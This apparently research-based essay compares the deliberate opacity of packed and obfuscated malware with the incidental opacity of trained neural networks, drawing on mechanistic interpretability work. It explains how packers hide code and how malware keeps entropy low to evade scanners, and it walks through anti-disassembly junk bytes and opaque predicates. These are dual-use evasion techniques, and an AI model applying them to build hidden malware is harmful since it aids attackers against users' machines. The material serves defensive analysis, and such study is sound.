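# Designed opacity in packed malware and incidental opacity in trained neural networks

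## Reading a program and reading a network

Reverse engineering means working out how something functions by examining it, without its plans. In computing, this usually means studying a program without its source code. Malware analysts do this routinely. They receive a hostile program as a file of machine instructions and need to learn what it would do to a computer and how to stop it. More recently, other researchers have borrowed the vocabulary for trained neural networks, the systems behind image classifiers and chatbots, and call their field mechanistic interpretability. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the term to the researcher Chris Olah and a series of articles that began in March 2020. It also quotes a 2021 definition that likens the work to turning a complicated binary back into source code that people can read.

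Malware analysts and neural network researchers can copy, run and inspect every byte of what they study, and they still cannot read it. Malware authors often make their programs hard to read to frustrate analysts, which is designed opacity. A neural network usually has incidental opacity, because training adjusts its numbers to reduce errors and the result happens to be hard to read. Ordinary commercial software is a useful starting point because it is also hard to read, although its makers were mostly just trying to make it fast.

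### What compilation discards

Programmers write source code in a language such as C, with names, comments and a visible layout of loops and conditions. A processor cannot run this text, so a compiler translates it, usually in stages. The compiler converts the source into an intermediate language, rewrites that version to run faster, and then produces the numeric instructions of a particular processor. The resulting file is the binary.

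A processor doesn't need most of what helps a person read a program. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) reports that compilation removes most variable names, function names and comments, along with much of the information about types (whether a value is a whole number, a piece of text or a record with several fields). Loops and conditionals become jumps from one address to another, and a data structure may survive only as a pattern of memory accesses at certain offsets.

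Analysts work from the bytes back towards source code in two steps. Disassembly translates the bytes into processor instructions, and a decompiler then tries to rebuild something like C from those instructions. Where information is missing, the decompiler has to substitute something else. *SK2Decompile* (2025) shows a function in a database program, deadlock_search, that decompiles to sub_FFB80, a label made from its memory address. In *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types* (2021), a programmer's point structure becomes two separate arrays of numbers because the decompiler cannot determine that the programmer meant them as a unit. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026) notes that types a decompiler cannot resolve get placeholders such as undefined4.

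Some of this loss is optional, because a compiler can attach debugging information that keeps names, types and user-defined structures. *DIRE* (2019), which presents a tool for guessing lost variable names, describes how much this information helps a decompiler, but software companies usually remove it before release. The rest of the loss is permanent, since different source programs can compile to the same instructions. An analyst can hope to recover a readable program that behaves the same way, but cannot tell from the instructions alone which source the programmer wrote.

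Optimization does a different kind of damage. The following fragment, modelled on an example by Basque, Bajaj and colleagues (2024), in *Ahoy SAILR! There is No Need to DREAM of C*, has invented names:

```
if (paid && member)
    print_receipt();
log_sale();
if (member)
    add_points();
```

After optimization and decompilation it might look like this:

```
if (a1 && a2) {
    sub_4010();
    sub_4020();
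    goto LABEL_1;
}
sub_4020();
if (a2) {
LABEL_1:
    sub_4030();
}
```

Whenever the first condition holds, the customer is a member, so the later test is redundant. The compiler therefore copied the middle call into the first branch and added a jump past the test. The program runs slightly faster, but a reader now has to work out why one function call appears twice and why a goto leads into the middle of another block.

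Basque and colleagues measured how often decompilers add gotos that programmers didn't write. In 7,355 functions from 26 Debian packages, the original source contained 1,367 gotos, while the output of the commercial decompiler Hex-Rays contained 6,115. The team's own method, SAILR, reduced that to 2,673 by identifying the transformations the GCC compiler applies and reversing them one by one. An older method, DREAM, is designed to produce no gotos at all, but the structure of its output was about twice as far from the original source as SAILR's. Cleaner output can therefore be less accurate, which is a risk for any method meant to give a simple account of a complicated object.

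The two kinds of loss also affect recovery differently. Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tested recovery methods built on language models against 45,000 samples and found that stripping names mainly hurt readability, while aggressive optimization lowered the methods' performance more generally. Optimization rearranges the program's logic, which stripping names leaves unchanged.

### Static and dynamic analysis

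An analyst can study a program without running it, which is static analysis, or run it and record what happens, which is dynamic analysis. Static methods such as disassembly and decompilation cover the whole file in principle, including code that runs once a year or only on a particular victim's machine. But they can miss anything that exists only while the program runs. Malware authors exploit this by packing, which means storing the real code compressed or encrypted until the program runs.

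The standard dynamic tool is the debugger, which pauses a program at chosen points (breakpoints) and displays its memory. *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda's (2022) notes on a call with the reverse engineer Itay Yona, gives the example of finding the code in Photoshop that checks the serial number. A wrong number produces a pop-up window, which on Windows requires a call to the system function MessageBoxA. The analyst puts a breakpoint on every such call, types a wrong number, and sees which breakpoint fires. The call stack, which lists the functions then in progress, leads back to the check, so the analyst doesn't have to read the rest of Photoshop. However, a run shows only the path the program took that time.

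Nanda remarks that the same division holds for neural networks, since a researcher can analyze either the weights or the network as it runs on various inputs.

### A network small enough to write out

Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. Feed them to two hidden neurons, h₁ and h₂, and feed those to one output, y:

```
h₁ = max(0, 1·x₁ + 1·x₂ + 0)
h₂ = max(0, 1·x₁ + 1·x₂ − 1)
y  = 1·h₁ − 2·h₂ + 0
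```

The nine numbers in these formulas are the weights. Specialists call the three added constants biases, but training sets them in the same way. The rule max(0, …), which replaces any negative result with zero, is the activation function. The values of h₁ and h₂ for a given input are the activations.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
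| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 exactly when the inputs differ. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. One feature here is "both inputs are on", which has its own neuron: h₂ is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. No single hidden neuron represents "exactly one input is on", but this feature corresponds to a direction in the network's activation space, the plane in which each pair (h₁, h₂) is a point. Measuring along the direction (1, −2), which means computing h₁ − 2h₂, gives 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. This is why researchers speak of features as directions, with a neuron being the special case of a direction that lies along an axis.

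A different network, with h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁) and y = h₁ + h₂, gives the same output on all four inputs. One of its hidden neurons detects "the first without the second" and the other detects the reverse. The hidden layer doesn't distinguish "both on" from "neither on", since both give (0, 0). Someone who saw only inputs and outputs couldn't tell the two networks apart, but someone who looked at the weights, or at the activations during a run, could.

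In practice, training sets these numbers automatically. It starts from random weights, measures the error on a set of examples (the loss), shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. This process doesn't restrict the weights to whole numbers. In the first network, tripling the weights that lead into h₁ and dividing the weight that leads out of it by three would make the numbers less tidy but leave the network's behavior unchanged. Real networks have millions to trillions of weights, none of which is labeled with its function.

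### Olah's comparison

In June 2022, Olah compared the two kinds of reading in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. The pairs in his comparison apply to the nine-number network as follows.

| In a program | In a network | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled binary | Weights | The nine numbers |
| Processor or virtual machine that executes it | Architecture | The wiring and the max(0, …) rule |
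| Contents of memory | Activations | The values of h₁ and h₂ |
| Variable | Feature (a neuron or a direction) | "Both inputs are on" |

A virtual machine is a program that executes another program's instructions. A neural network's architecture corresponds to the virtual machine because it is a fixed procedure, and the weights determine what it computes.

Olah uses the comparison to argue that finding the variables is the central task of the field. He starts with the number of possible inputs. The example has four, so a table can describe its behavior completely. A network with 300 on-off inputs has about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to test. Reverse engineers face the same problem with software and avoid it by reading the code, which is a short description of what the program does on all its inputs. A network's weights are also a finite description, and could be used the same way if someone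 could read them.

An instruction such as y = x + 5 means little to a reader who does not know what x and y stand for. Likewise, a weight only describes how strongly one activation affects a later one, so the reader has to understand the activations first. A network can have thousands of activations, and the space of values they can take is far too large to explore point by point. Computer memory has just as large a space of possible states, but programmers can divide it into variables and think about each one separately. Olah concludes that a network's activations must also be divisible into parts that can be understood independently. He allows an exception for some special architectures, such as attention-only transformers, whose operations researchers can describe directly in terms of inputs and outputs.

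Programmers spend much effort splitting code into small functions. Olah thinks this modularity makes understanding easier once it is possible at all. A program written as one giant function would be unpleasant to read, but one whose memory did not divide into meaningful variables would be far worse.

Software is easier to read partly because processors operate on whole bytes, which encourages programmers and compilers to keep each piece of information in one place. Olah suggests that activation functions similarly encourage networks to align features with neurons, because they act on each neuron separately. This is often not enough, and a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. The main suspected cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Nanda's notes describe this as a large disanalogy, because software represents its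 inputs in standard, familiar ways, whereas finding the representations in a network takes a great deal of work.

A neural network is hard to read because researchers don't know what its weights and activations represent. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), who had already compared weights to assembly instructions, point out in *Visualizing Weights* that researchers can observe every one of these values. They liken their pictures of what activates a neuron to the variable names a reverse engineer writes next to registers.

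Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) do not accept Olah's order of work. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they object that methods for splitting up activations describe the data passing through a network but reveal too little about the weights that do the computing. They split the weights themselves into simple pieces, few of which matter on any one input, and applied the method to a language model with 67 million parameters. This shifts the emphasis roughly from segmenting memory to segmenting instructions. Olah's problem remains, since somebody still has to say what the values mean. Braun and colleagues interpret a piece partly by looking at the text on which it becomes active.

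Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, no longer hopes to reverse-engineer models completely, according to Rob Wiblin's introduction to a July 2025 interview.

### Three sources of difficulty

An object can be hard to read because someone made it so on purpose, as a by-product of making it efficient, or by accident. In the sociological literature, Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, makes a related distinction between deliberate corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the opacity that comes from machine learning itself. Her category of secrecy is mostly about withholding information, though, and a malware analyst already has the complete file. The objects considered here are fully available for inspection but still hard to understand.

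Packers and obfuscators are designed to frustrate analysis. They start with a readable program and make it harder to read, and people accept the added computing time and file size only for that reason.

Efficiency, by contrast, can make a program opaque without anyone intending it. In the sales example, the optimizer duplicated a call to save a test, and it would have done the same if every customer had received the source code. Something similar seems to hold for networks. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained with most weights forced to zero, which makes their inner workings easier to trace, but it acknowledges that this kind of training is inefficient. If making networks legible requires less efficient training, that would help explain why ordinary training produces networks that are hard to read.

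Accident is harder to demonstrate, since a strange-looking weight may have a use that nobody has spotted. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, from Transformer Circuits Thread, describes a good candidate. The researchers trained a small model to predict the next fragment of text and calculated how strongly each fragment directly favors each possible successor. The strongest such connection for "IN" was to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so the connection makes the prediction worse whenever it influences the output. The researchers attribute this to compression, because the model passes thousands of possible fragments through a channel 256 numbers wide and unrelated connections interfere with each other. This makes the useless weight a side effect of saving space, and suggests that accident and efficiency can't be sharply separated in trained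 networks.

Opacity is designed if its purpose is to frustrate analysis, but an analyst who has only the file must sometimes guess at the purpose. A company may strip the names from a binary to make the file smaller or to slow down competitors, and the resulting bytes are the same in both cases.

The guess matters because a method can depend on it without the analyst noticing. SAILR assumes a compiler that engineers built, with a finite set of patterns that someone can learn and reverse, but it doesn't assume that anyone hid anything. A method for packed malware may make the narrower assumption that the author disguised a working program and had to ship the means of undoing the disguise so that the program could still run. A trained network has no earlier clear version and no routine that restores one. For each malware analysis technique, then, the question is whether it works on anything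 that computes, only on something that a person designed, or only where a person was trying to hide something.

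## How packers hide code and how running it exposes the code

A packed file contains a compressed or encrypted program and a short routine, the stub, that restores the program. The first packers were made to save disk space. Malware authors adopted them because a disassembler can read only the stub's instructions in a packed file.

### From the stored file to the running program

When someone opens a program, Windows copies the file into memory and starts executing it at the entry point, an address given in the file's header. In a packed program, the entry point leads to the stub instead of the programmer's own code, as it would in an ordinary program. The stub decodes the encoded data and writes the original instructions into memory.

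A Windows program carries an import table, which lists the system functions it calls and so gives an analyst a rough idea of its purpose. Packers commonly erase this table, according to *Deep Packer Inspection* (Ugarte-Pedrero, Balzarotti and colleagues, 2015), so the stub often has to rebuild it by loading each library and looking up each function's address. The stub then jumps to the original entry point, a step analysts call the tail jump, and the program runs as if it had never been packed.

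A packer can hide code with a very simple method. *Prevalence and Impact of Low-Entropy Packing Schemes in the Malware Ecosystem* (Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues, 2020) describes a malware sample from the berbew family whose stub decrypts the program with XOR, an operation that compares two bytes bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Applying the same key twice restores the original, so one short loop can both encrypt and decrypt. The stub contains the key, 0x6d02676d.

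An analyst who finds such a key can decrypt the file by hand. But the next sample may use another key or another method, so it is usually easier to let the stub unpack the code and then save a copy of the memory, known as a dump.

### Six types of packer

A dump taken at the tail jump captures the whole program if all of it is in memory at that moment. Ugarte-Pedrero's team classified packers by how far they depart from this simple case. Their basic unit is the layer. Code loaded from the file is layer 0, code that layer 0 writes and the processor then executes is layer 1, and so on.

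The team ran two collections of files in an emulator, which imitates a whole computer in software and can record every instruction. One contained 685 samples made with off-the-shelf packers. The other came from malware that users submitted to the Anubis analysis service between 2007 and 2014 and that standard tools could not match to any known packer. Of 7,729 such files, 6,088 unpacked code while running.

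| Type | How the original code appears | Off-the-shelf packers | Custom-packed malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | One routine restores the program and jumps to it | 173 (25.3%) | 443 (7.3%) |
| II | Several routines run in sequence, each restoring the next | 56 (8.2%) | 752 (12.4%) |
| III | Routines also jump back to earlier layers, but finish before the program starts | 352 (51.4%) | 3,993 (65.6%) |
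| IV | The whole program is in memory at some moment, but other packer code keeps running alongside it | 86 (12.6%) | 843 (13.8%) |
| V | The packer restores each piece when execution reaches it, and leaves it there | 6 (0.9%) | 46 (0.8%) |
| VI | The packer restores each piece and hides it again afterwards | 12 (1.8%) | 11 (0.2%) |

The best-known Type I packer is UPX, a free compressor. Type III is by far the most common type among custom packers, though its count may be somewhat high because the team's software defaults to Type III whenever it cannot separate the packer's code from the program's.

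A packer can add layers without hiding the program better. One sample protected with ACProtect, a Type IV packer, had 216 layers, but the original code was in the second, and the others held protective routines. ACProtect also changes addresses in the import table so that calls to certain Windows functions go first to its own code, which checks for a debugger before passing them on.

Armadillo, a commercial product that can produce Type VI files, runs the protected program as a child process and attaches to it from a parent process, as a debugger would. The child's memory pages start marked as non-executable. When execution reaches one of them, the processor raises an exception, the parent writes the decrypted page into the child's memory, and the child continues. Only one piece of the program is readable at any time, so the analyst has to take many dumps and join them. Pages that the program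 doesn't reach during the run stay encrypted.

Few malware authors used Types V and VI, which together account for 57 of the 6,088 custom-packed files. The mix of types stayed roughly constant over the period. Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues suggest that a Type III packer may already be good enough against automated scanners. The more complex types take more work to write and slow the program down.

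Calvet, Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues (2015) questioned in *WaveAtlas* how representative the Anubis files were, since the collection depended on who used the service. They instead took 100 working samples from each of six prominent malware families, including Conficker and Storm Worm, and expected the harmful code to be in the last layer each time. The code that created files, contacted the network or otherwise changed the system was in the last layer in 72.95% of the samples and in the layer before it in another 24.96%.

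Those exceptions came from Conficker and Ramnit, whose main code wrote short snippets into Windows library functions to intercept calls. The snippets counted as a new layer because the program wrote and then executed them. An unpacker that kept only the last layer would have saved the snippets and discarded the main code.

### Detecting code that a program writes and then executes

Generic unpackers have to find the hidden code without knowing which packer produced the file. Most look for memory that the program writes and then executes during the same run.

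Mantovani's team built a tool of this kind, Packer Detector, which runs a sample in an emulator for up to 40 minutes. Suppose an instruction at address 0x1234 writes two bytes, to addresses 0x1000 and 0x1001. The tool adds both addresses to a list, along with 0x1234. If the processor later executes an instruction at 0x1000, the tool copies the entry for 0x1000 to a second list. At the end of the run, long stretches of neighboring addresses in the second list mark the unpacked code.

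Earlier tools made different trade-offs between precision and speed. Ugarte-Pedrero's team describes two from 2007, Renovo and OmniUnpack. Renovo follows every instruction in an emulator and saves a snapshot at each new layer. OmniUnpack tracks only whole memory pages, but it is fast enough to call an antivirus scanner whenever new code is about to run. PolyUnpack (2006) compares the instructions that run with those in a static disassembly.

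None of this requires breaking the encryption, because the stub has already decrypted the code. But some programs write and run code without hiding anything. For example, a web browser's just-in-time compiler speeds up scripts by producing machine instructions while the program is running. Packer Detector therefore ignores library code and anything under 800 bytes, so it could miss a very small packed program.

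A bigger problem is that the sample has to run properly. It may crash, need a missing file or a particular command-line argument, or detect the analysis environment and stop, as the next section describes. In *When Malware is Packin’ Heat*, Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues (2020) give an idea of how much this matters. They used a commercial sandbox (an isolated machine for running suspicious files), Ugarte-Pedrero's software and several signature scanners, and found no sign of packing in 5,752 malicious files. When they inspected 20 of these files by hand, chosen at random, they found unpacking routines in 18.

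An unpacker that finds newly written code still needs a rule for what to save and when. According to Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues, generic unpackers tend to assume that the whole program is in memory at some moment, that it occupies the last layer, that the packer has finished before the program starts, and that everything happens in one process. Each assumption fails for some real files. For instance, the original code was outside the last layer in 14% of the custom-packed samples, and 17.6% of the off-the-shelf samples used two processes. As of 2015, the team knew of no generic unpacker that had dealt with Types V and VI.

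### Byte entropy

Emulation can take many minutes per file, so antivirus companies and researchers also want a quick static test for packing. The traditional one relies on the fact that compressed or encrypted data looks random. In ordinary machine code some byte values are much more common than others, while good encryption makes all 256 values about equally frequent. Shannon entropy measures this evenness:

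H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the fraction of bytes with a given value, and the sum is over all the values that occur. H is 0 if every byte is the same and 8 bits per byte if all 256 values are equally common.

Take eight bytes of which four are 00, two are 8B, one is 55 and one is FF. The shares are ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛, and their contributions to H are 0.5, 0.5, 0.375 and 0.375, which add up to 1.75 bits. Encrypting the bytes with XOR changes the result only if the key is longer than one byte:

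| Version | Bytes | H |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 00 00 00 00 8B 8B 55 FF | 1.75 |
| XOR with the key 32 | 32 32 32 32 B9 B9 67 CD | 1.75 |
| XOR with the key 32 A7 | 32 A7 32 A7 B9 2C 67 58 | 2.5 |

A one-byte key always replaces a given value with the same new value, so the frequencies stay the same. A two-byte key turns some of the zeros into 32 and others into A7, which spreads the values out. A strong cipher would probably make all eight bytes different, giving an entropy of 3 bits per byte, the maximum for eight bytes.

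Mantovani and colleagues made the same comparison for the code sections of 1,000 executables from ten popular Windows applications. The plain code had an average entropy of about 6.2 bits per byte. Encrypting it with a random two-byte key raised the average to 6.7, and a three-byte key raised it to about 7.0, the threshold many tools use to classify a file as packed.

### Packing that keeps entropy low

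A malware author who knows the entropy threshold can stay below it. The berbew key has four bytes, but the first and last are identical, which keeps the entropy of the encrypted code down to 6.9. Mantovani's team suspects the repetition was deliberate.

To find out how often this happens, the team collected 50,000 Windows malware files, submitted to the scanning service VirusTotal between 2013 and 2019, in which every section had an entropy below 7.0. After discarding samples that did too little when run, they had 46,295 left, of which 14,583 (31.5%) restored and executed hidden code. In another 5,386 files, the malware writers had put high-entropy data in gaps outside the sections, where the usual checks miss it.

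XOR accounted for 76.7% of the low-entropy schemes, often with a short key. Other malware authors disguised data that they had already encrypted. Base64, a standard way of writing binary data as text, uses 64 symbols, so the entropy of its output cannot exceed log₂ 64 = 6 bits per byte. Padding can also lower entropy, since inserting the same byte after every byte of perfectly random data reduces it from 8 bits per byte to about 5.

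A loader used by the GreyEnergy espionage group only changed the order of the bytes. It rearranged blocks of 256 bytes, then shuffled the bytes inside larger blocks, following a table that the unpacking code could reconstruct. The packed and unpacked data had the same entropy because entropy depends on how often byte values occur, not on where they occur.

Other static clues helped only partly. Mantovani's team trained several classifiers on the features that 15 earlier studies had proposed for spotting packers. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, missed between 29% and 33% of the packed files, depending on how the team split the data. A small neural network missed 12% to 16% but wrongly flagged 6% to 7% of the unpacked ones.

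The counts of packer types in the earlier table leave out packers designed to keep entropy below 7, because Ugarte-Pedrero's team chose its custom-packed malware by looking for sections with entropy above that level.

### How common packing is

Published figures for the prevalence of packing vary widely, partly because researchers count different things.

| Period | Files | Share packed | Reported by |
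|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Malware | More than 92% | An earlier count cited by Calvet and colleagues |
| 2010 | 100,000 malware samples, 56% from one family | More than 95% | Daniel Reynaud's thesis, cited by Calvet and colleagues |
| 2007–2015 | Samples from six prominent malware families | 98.28% | Calvet and colleagues |
| 2014 | Software downloaded from the web | 58% of malicious and 54% of benign files, counting known packers only | An earlier study cited by Aghakhani and colleagues |
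| 2015–2018 | Files from a security company's customers | About 75% of malware, up to 50% of benign files | Aghakhani and colleagues |
| 2013–2019 | Malware with entropy below 7.0 | 31.5% | Mantovani and colleagues |

The dates for the six families are the years they were active. Aghakhani's team describes its figures as a lower bound, and its manual inspection of supposedly unpacked malware suggests why. None of the counts extends past 2019, so they are weak evidence about malware in 2026.

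Software companies also pack their products to protect trade secrets and discourage unlicensed copying, sometimes with the same tools that malware authors use. If up to half of benign programs are packed, a scanner that treats packing as a sign of malice will raise many false alarms.

### Classifiers that mistake packing for malice

Several antivirus companies sell products that use machine learning to classify files without running them. Aghakhani's team wanted to know what such a classifier learns from packed files. They took 50,724 executables found in circulation and packed them with nine off-the-shelf packers and one of their own. This produced another 341,444 executables, for a total of 392,168, and let the team compare versions of the same program packed in different ways. Their classifier, a random forest, used 56,543 static features, such as header fields, imported functions, text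 strings and short byte sequences.

The researchers first trained the classifier on unpacked benign files and packed malware, a mix that could easily arise by accident. It then wrongly flagged 23.40% of packed benign files but only 2.64% of unpacked ones. In a more extreme test, they used some packers only for benign training files and the rest only for malicious ones, then swapped the packers for testing. Accuracy fell to between 0.01% and 12.57% because the classifier had learned to recognize the packers.

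The classifier did much better when each packer appeared equally often among the benign and malicious training files. It misclassified roughly 12% of benign and 11% of malicious files, even though it had trained on no unpacked examples. This is better than many researchers would have expected with encrypted programs. The classifier could do this because the packers left parts of the original file untouched, including the headers of compressed archives stored inside it. These headers happened to be more common in benign programs. Such a clue can improve accuracy even if it is unrelated to what the program does.

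Clues of this kind depend on the packer. The team next left one packer at a time out of the training data and tested the classifier on files made with it. The false-positive rate was 83.06% for kkrunchy, 47.49% for PECompact, 43.65% for tElock, and between 5.16% and 17.42% for the other six packers. The classifier had come to rely, for example, on version information, which kkrunchy removes but most of the others keep. Many malware authors write their own packers, so the classifier may also perform poorly in ordinary use.

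The researchers' own packer encrypts the entire program with AES, a strong standard cipher. The classifier was still 72.67% accurate on these files, mostly because the benign programs in the collection were larger and encryption doesn't hide size. When the team removed size and entropy and repeated feature selection on the remaining features, accuracy fell to chance level, 50%.

Commercial products also did badly. In February 2019 the team submitted thousands of benign and malicious files for each packer to VirusTotal and examined the results from six engines that their makers described as using machine learning on static features. The engines flagged between 67% and 92% of the benign files, depending on the engine and the packer. One engine flagged 81.48% of benign files packed with PELock and 81.68% of malicious ones, so its verdict on those files was practically useless for telling whether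 a program was harmful.

The error can also spread to new classifiers, because researchers often use VirusTotal's verdicts to label their training files. If those files include packed benign programs labeled as malware, the new classifier learns the same mistake.

### Naming the packer in 2026

Unpacking a file before classifying it avoids much of this trouble, but an unpacker written for one packer usually fails on another, so the analyst first has to identify the packer. Zhong, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Validation of Packer Identification Tools*, tested identification tools on about 160,000 Windows executables from 2017 to 2026. They had no reliable labels, so they used 81 unpackers and took an unpacker's success on a file as evidence that the corresponding packer had produced it.

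The tools often disagreed. For one file protected with Themida, different tools identified the packer as UPX, ASPack and tElock, and another found no packing. On the initial collection of about 130,000 files, the best tool identified the right packer for only 49.6% of the packed samples. The same tool reached 64.3% on a separate test set, where the average for seven tools was 44.8%. On the simpler task of detecting whether a file was packed, the average was 63.6%.

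A file packed with MEW typically has blocks with very high entropy, but also long runs of zeros and appended data that lower its average. One tool that applied an entropy threshold of 7.0 to the whole file detected only 1.4% of MEW samples.

Combining the signatures of all seven tools raised correct identification on the test set to 65.2%. The unpackers' developers had already written checks into their source code to recognize the files they could handle, and adding these checks produced a larger gain, to 89.6%. For Themida, detection on the initial collection rose from 8.6% to 97.1%.

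These percentages are recall, the share of packed files that a tool identifies as packed. Zhong and colleagues do not report how often the tools wrongly call an unpacked file packed, and a tool that called every file packed would achieve perfect recall. The method also requires someone to have written a working unpacker, so the results probably apply more to established packers than to custom ones.

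The team then tested 14 malware classifiers before and after correcting the packer labels and unpacking the files accordingly. Precision, the share of a classifier's positive results that are correct, rose by 13.6 percentage points on average. Much of this gain came from one classifier that had been almost useless before the correction. The other 13 gained 7.4 points on average, which suggests that packing had been obscuring real differences between the programs.

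### Why the hidden code has to appear

Unpacking works because a processor can't execute packed code directly. However strong the cipher, the decrypted instructions must be in memory when the processor runs them. The AES packer in Aghakhani's experiment defeated static classifiers but still had to include its own key. Armadillo limits how much code is readable at once and for how long, but it can't keep all of the code hidden. Unpacking exposes only code that runs, however, and it can't recover the original instructions from virtualization obfuscators, which replace them permanently.

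Running a trained network doesn't have to expose any hidden code, because the software calculates directly with the weights and leaves them unchanged. A company may encrypt the weights to prevent theft, and the software must then decrypt them before use, but decryption only recovers the numbers that training produced.

A memory dump of an unpacked program contains instructions that a standard disassembler can translate, because the packer hid code that was already readable. A dump from a running neural network, by contrast, contains the weights the researcher already had and the activations for one input, which still need interpreting.

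## How anti-disassembly tricks and environment checks mislead analysis tools

An analyst who has dumped an unpacked program from memory still needs a disassembler to translate its bytes into instructions, and the disassembler can get this wrong. On x86 processors, the kind in most Windows PCs, an instruction can be 1 to 15 bytes long, and nothing in the file marks where each one begins. A disassembler that starts at the wrong byte rarely hits an error, because the instruction set is so dense that random bytes mostly decode to valid instructions, as Roundy and Miller (2013) note in *Binary-Code Obfuscations in Prevalent Packer Tools*. Malware authors can therefore make a disassembler show code that never runs and miss code that does.

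### Linear sweep and recursive traversal

Linear sweep is one of two basic ways to disassemble a program without running it. It starts at the first byte of the code section, decodes one instruction, moves to the byte after it and repeats. The free tool objdump works this way. The method goes wrong if the section contains anything other than code.

Recursive traversal starts at the entry point and follows the program's possible paths. After an ordinary instruction, it continues with the next one. At an unconditional jump, it continues at the destination, and at a conditional jump, it explores both outcomes. At a call, it explores both the function and the instruction after the call, where the program should resume. The method skips data between pieces of code, but it misses code that the program reaches only through an address calculated at run time.

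Seven bytes of 32-bit code are enough to show the difference:

EB 01 E8 31 C0 40 C3

Linear sweep decodes them as two instructions:

```
EB 01             jmp   (skip one byte)
E8 31 C0 40 C3    call  (an address about a billion bytes away)
```

The processor executes something else:

```
EB 01             jmp   (skip one byte)
E8                      (never executed)
31 C0             xor   eax, eax
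40                inc   eax
C3                ret
```

E8 is the first byte of a call instruction, which uses the next four bytes as the distance to its destination. Here it is an inserted junk byte that the program never executes. Linear sweep ignores the jump, decodes E8 as the start of a call and reads the rest of the function as the distance. The processor jumps over E8, sets the register eax to zero, adds one and returns. Functions normally leave their result in eax, so this one returns 1.

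Recursive traversal handles the trick because it follows the jump to 31 and never decodes E8, but it has other weaknesses. Kruegel, Robertson and colleagues (2004), in *Static Disassembly of Obfuscated Binaries*, studied an obfuscator by Linn and Debray that replaces ordinary calls with calls to a single "branch function". This function looks up the real destination in a table and jumps there. It also moves the return address forward a few bytes, so the obfuscator can put junk directly after the call, where a recursive disassembler continues decoding.

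On eight obfuscated benchmark programs, objdump found an average of 60.91% of the real instructions. The commercial disassembler IDA Pro, which relied mainly on recursive traversal, found only 34.55%. It decoded the junk after calls and never reached many functions because no visible call led to them.

Kruegel's team wrote a disassembler that found 90.10% of the instructions. When the same bytes could be read in several ways, it selected a reading based partly on how often each instruction, and each pair of neighboring instructions, occurs in ordinary programs. The team then added a small simulator that ran the branch function and calculated how many bytes to skip after each call, which raised the figure to 96.92%. This worked because the obfuscated program had to contain the lookup tables in order to run, much as a packed program has to contain its unpacking routine.

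These percentages don't fall when a disassembler lists instructions that aren't real. Roundy and Miller also doubt that the general method would do as well on other obfuscators, because it relies on regular patterns at the start of functions, and most obfuscated code lacks those patterns.

### Opaque predicates

A small change makes the seven-byte example work against recursive traversal too. Instead of an unconditional jump, the programmer uses a conditional jump whose condition always holds:

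```
      mov   ecx, [x]
      lea   eax, [ecx+1]
      imul  eax, ecx       ; eax = x(x+1)
      test  al, 1          ; is the result odd?
      jz    real           ; if not, jump
      E8                   ; junk byte
real: xor   eax, eax
      inc   eax
      ret
```

From the jump onward, the bytes are the same as before except that 74 replaces EB. One of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, so x(x+1) is always even and the program always jumps. If the product is too large for a 32-bit register, the processor discards a multiple of 2³², so the result is still even.

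A recursive disassembler normally doesn't do this algebra, so it explores both outcomes. On one path it decodes E8 and the next four bytes as a call, and on the other it decodes the real instructions. The two readings overlap, and most disassemblers display only one.

A condition like this is called an opaque predicate. Whoever obfuscates the code knows its outcome in advance, but an analysis tool has to work it out. The standard reference, *Manufacturing Cheap, Resilient, and Stealthy Opaque Constructs* (Collberg, Thomborson and Low, 1998), describes an obfuscator for Java, whose compiled form is easy to decompile. Kruegel's disassembler treated every conditional jump as if it could go either way, which was safe in its tests only because Linn and Debray's obfuscator did not use opaque predicates.

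*Targeting Infeasibility Questions on Obfuscated Codes* (David, Bardin and Marion, 2016) gives a less obvious example from the obfuscator O-LLVM, in which the program jumps only if 7y² − 1 = x². The jump never happens, because a square divided by 4 leaves a remainder of 0 or 1, so 7y² − 1 leaves 3 or 2 and cannot equal x².

Running the program can't prove that a branch is never taken, since a branch that wasn't taken in a thousand runs might be taken in the next. David's team therefore combined a recorded run with a proof. Their tool starts at the suspicious branch, works backwards through a fixed number of instructions, and turns them into a formula. An automatic solver then checks whether any values would send the program down the other path. In the example above, the solver would find no 32-bit x that makes x(x+1) odd, so the tool would mark the path as dead.

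If the method goes back only as far as the test instruction, it leaves out the multiplication, so the solver treats an odd result as possible and the tool misses the trick. The method can also declare a live path dead if the program can reach the branch by a route not taken in the recorded run. David and colleagues report that both errors were rare in their experiments. *LOOP* (2015) also applies a solver to a recorded run. It looks for conditions that are always constant and for conditions that are constant only because of an earlier condition.

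David's team used their tool on X-Tunnel, which they describe as government-grade malware. After identifying its opaque predicates, they could discard almost 50% of the instructions as dead or serving only the obfuscation. The method would also find a branch that a programmer had made impossible by mistake, because it doesn't depend on recognizing a particular formula or on anyone having intended to mislead.

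### What common packers do

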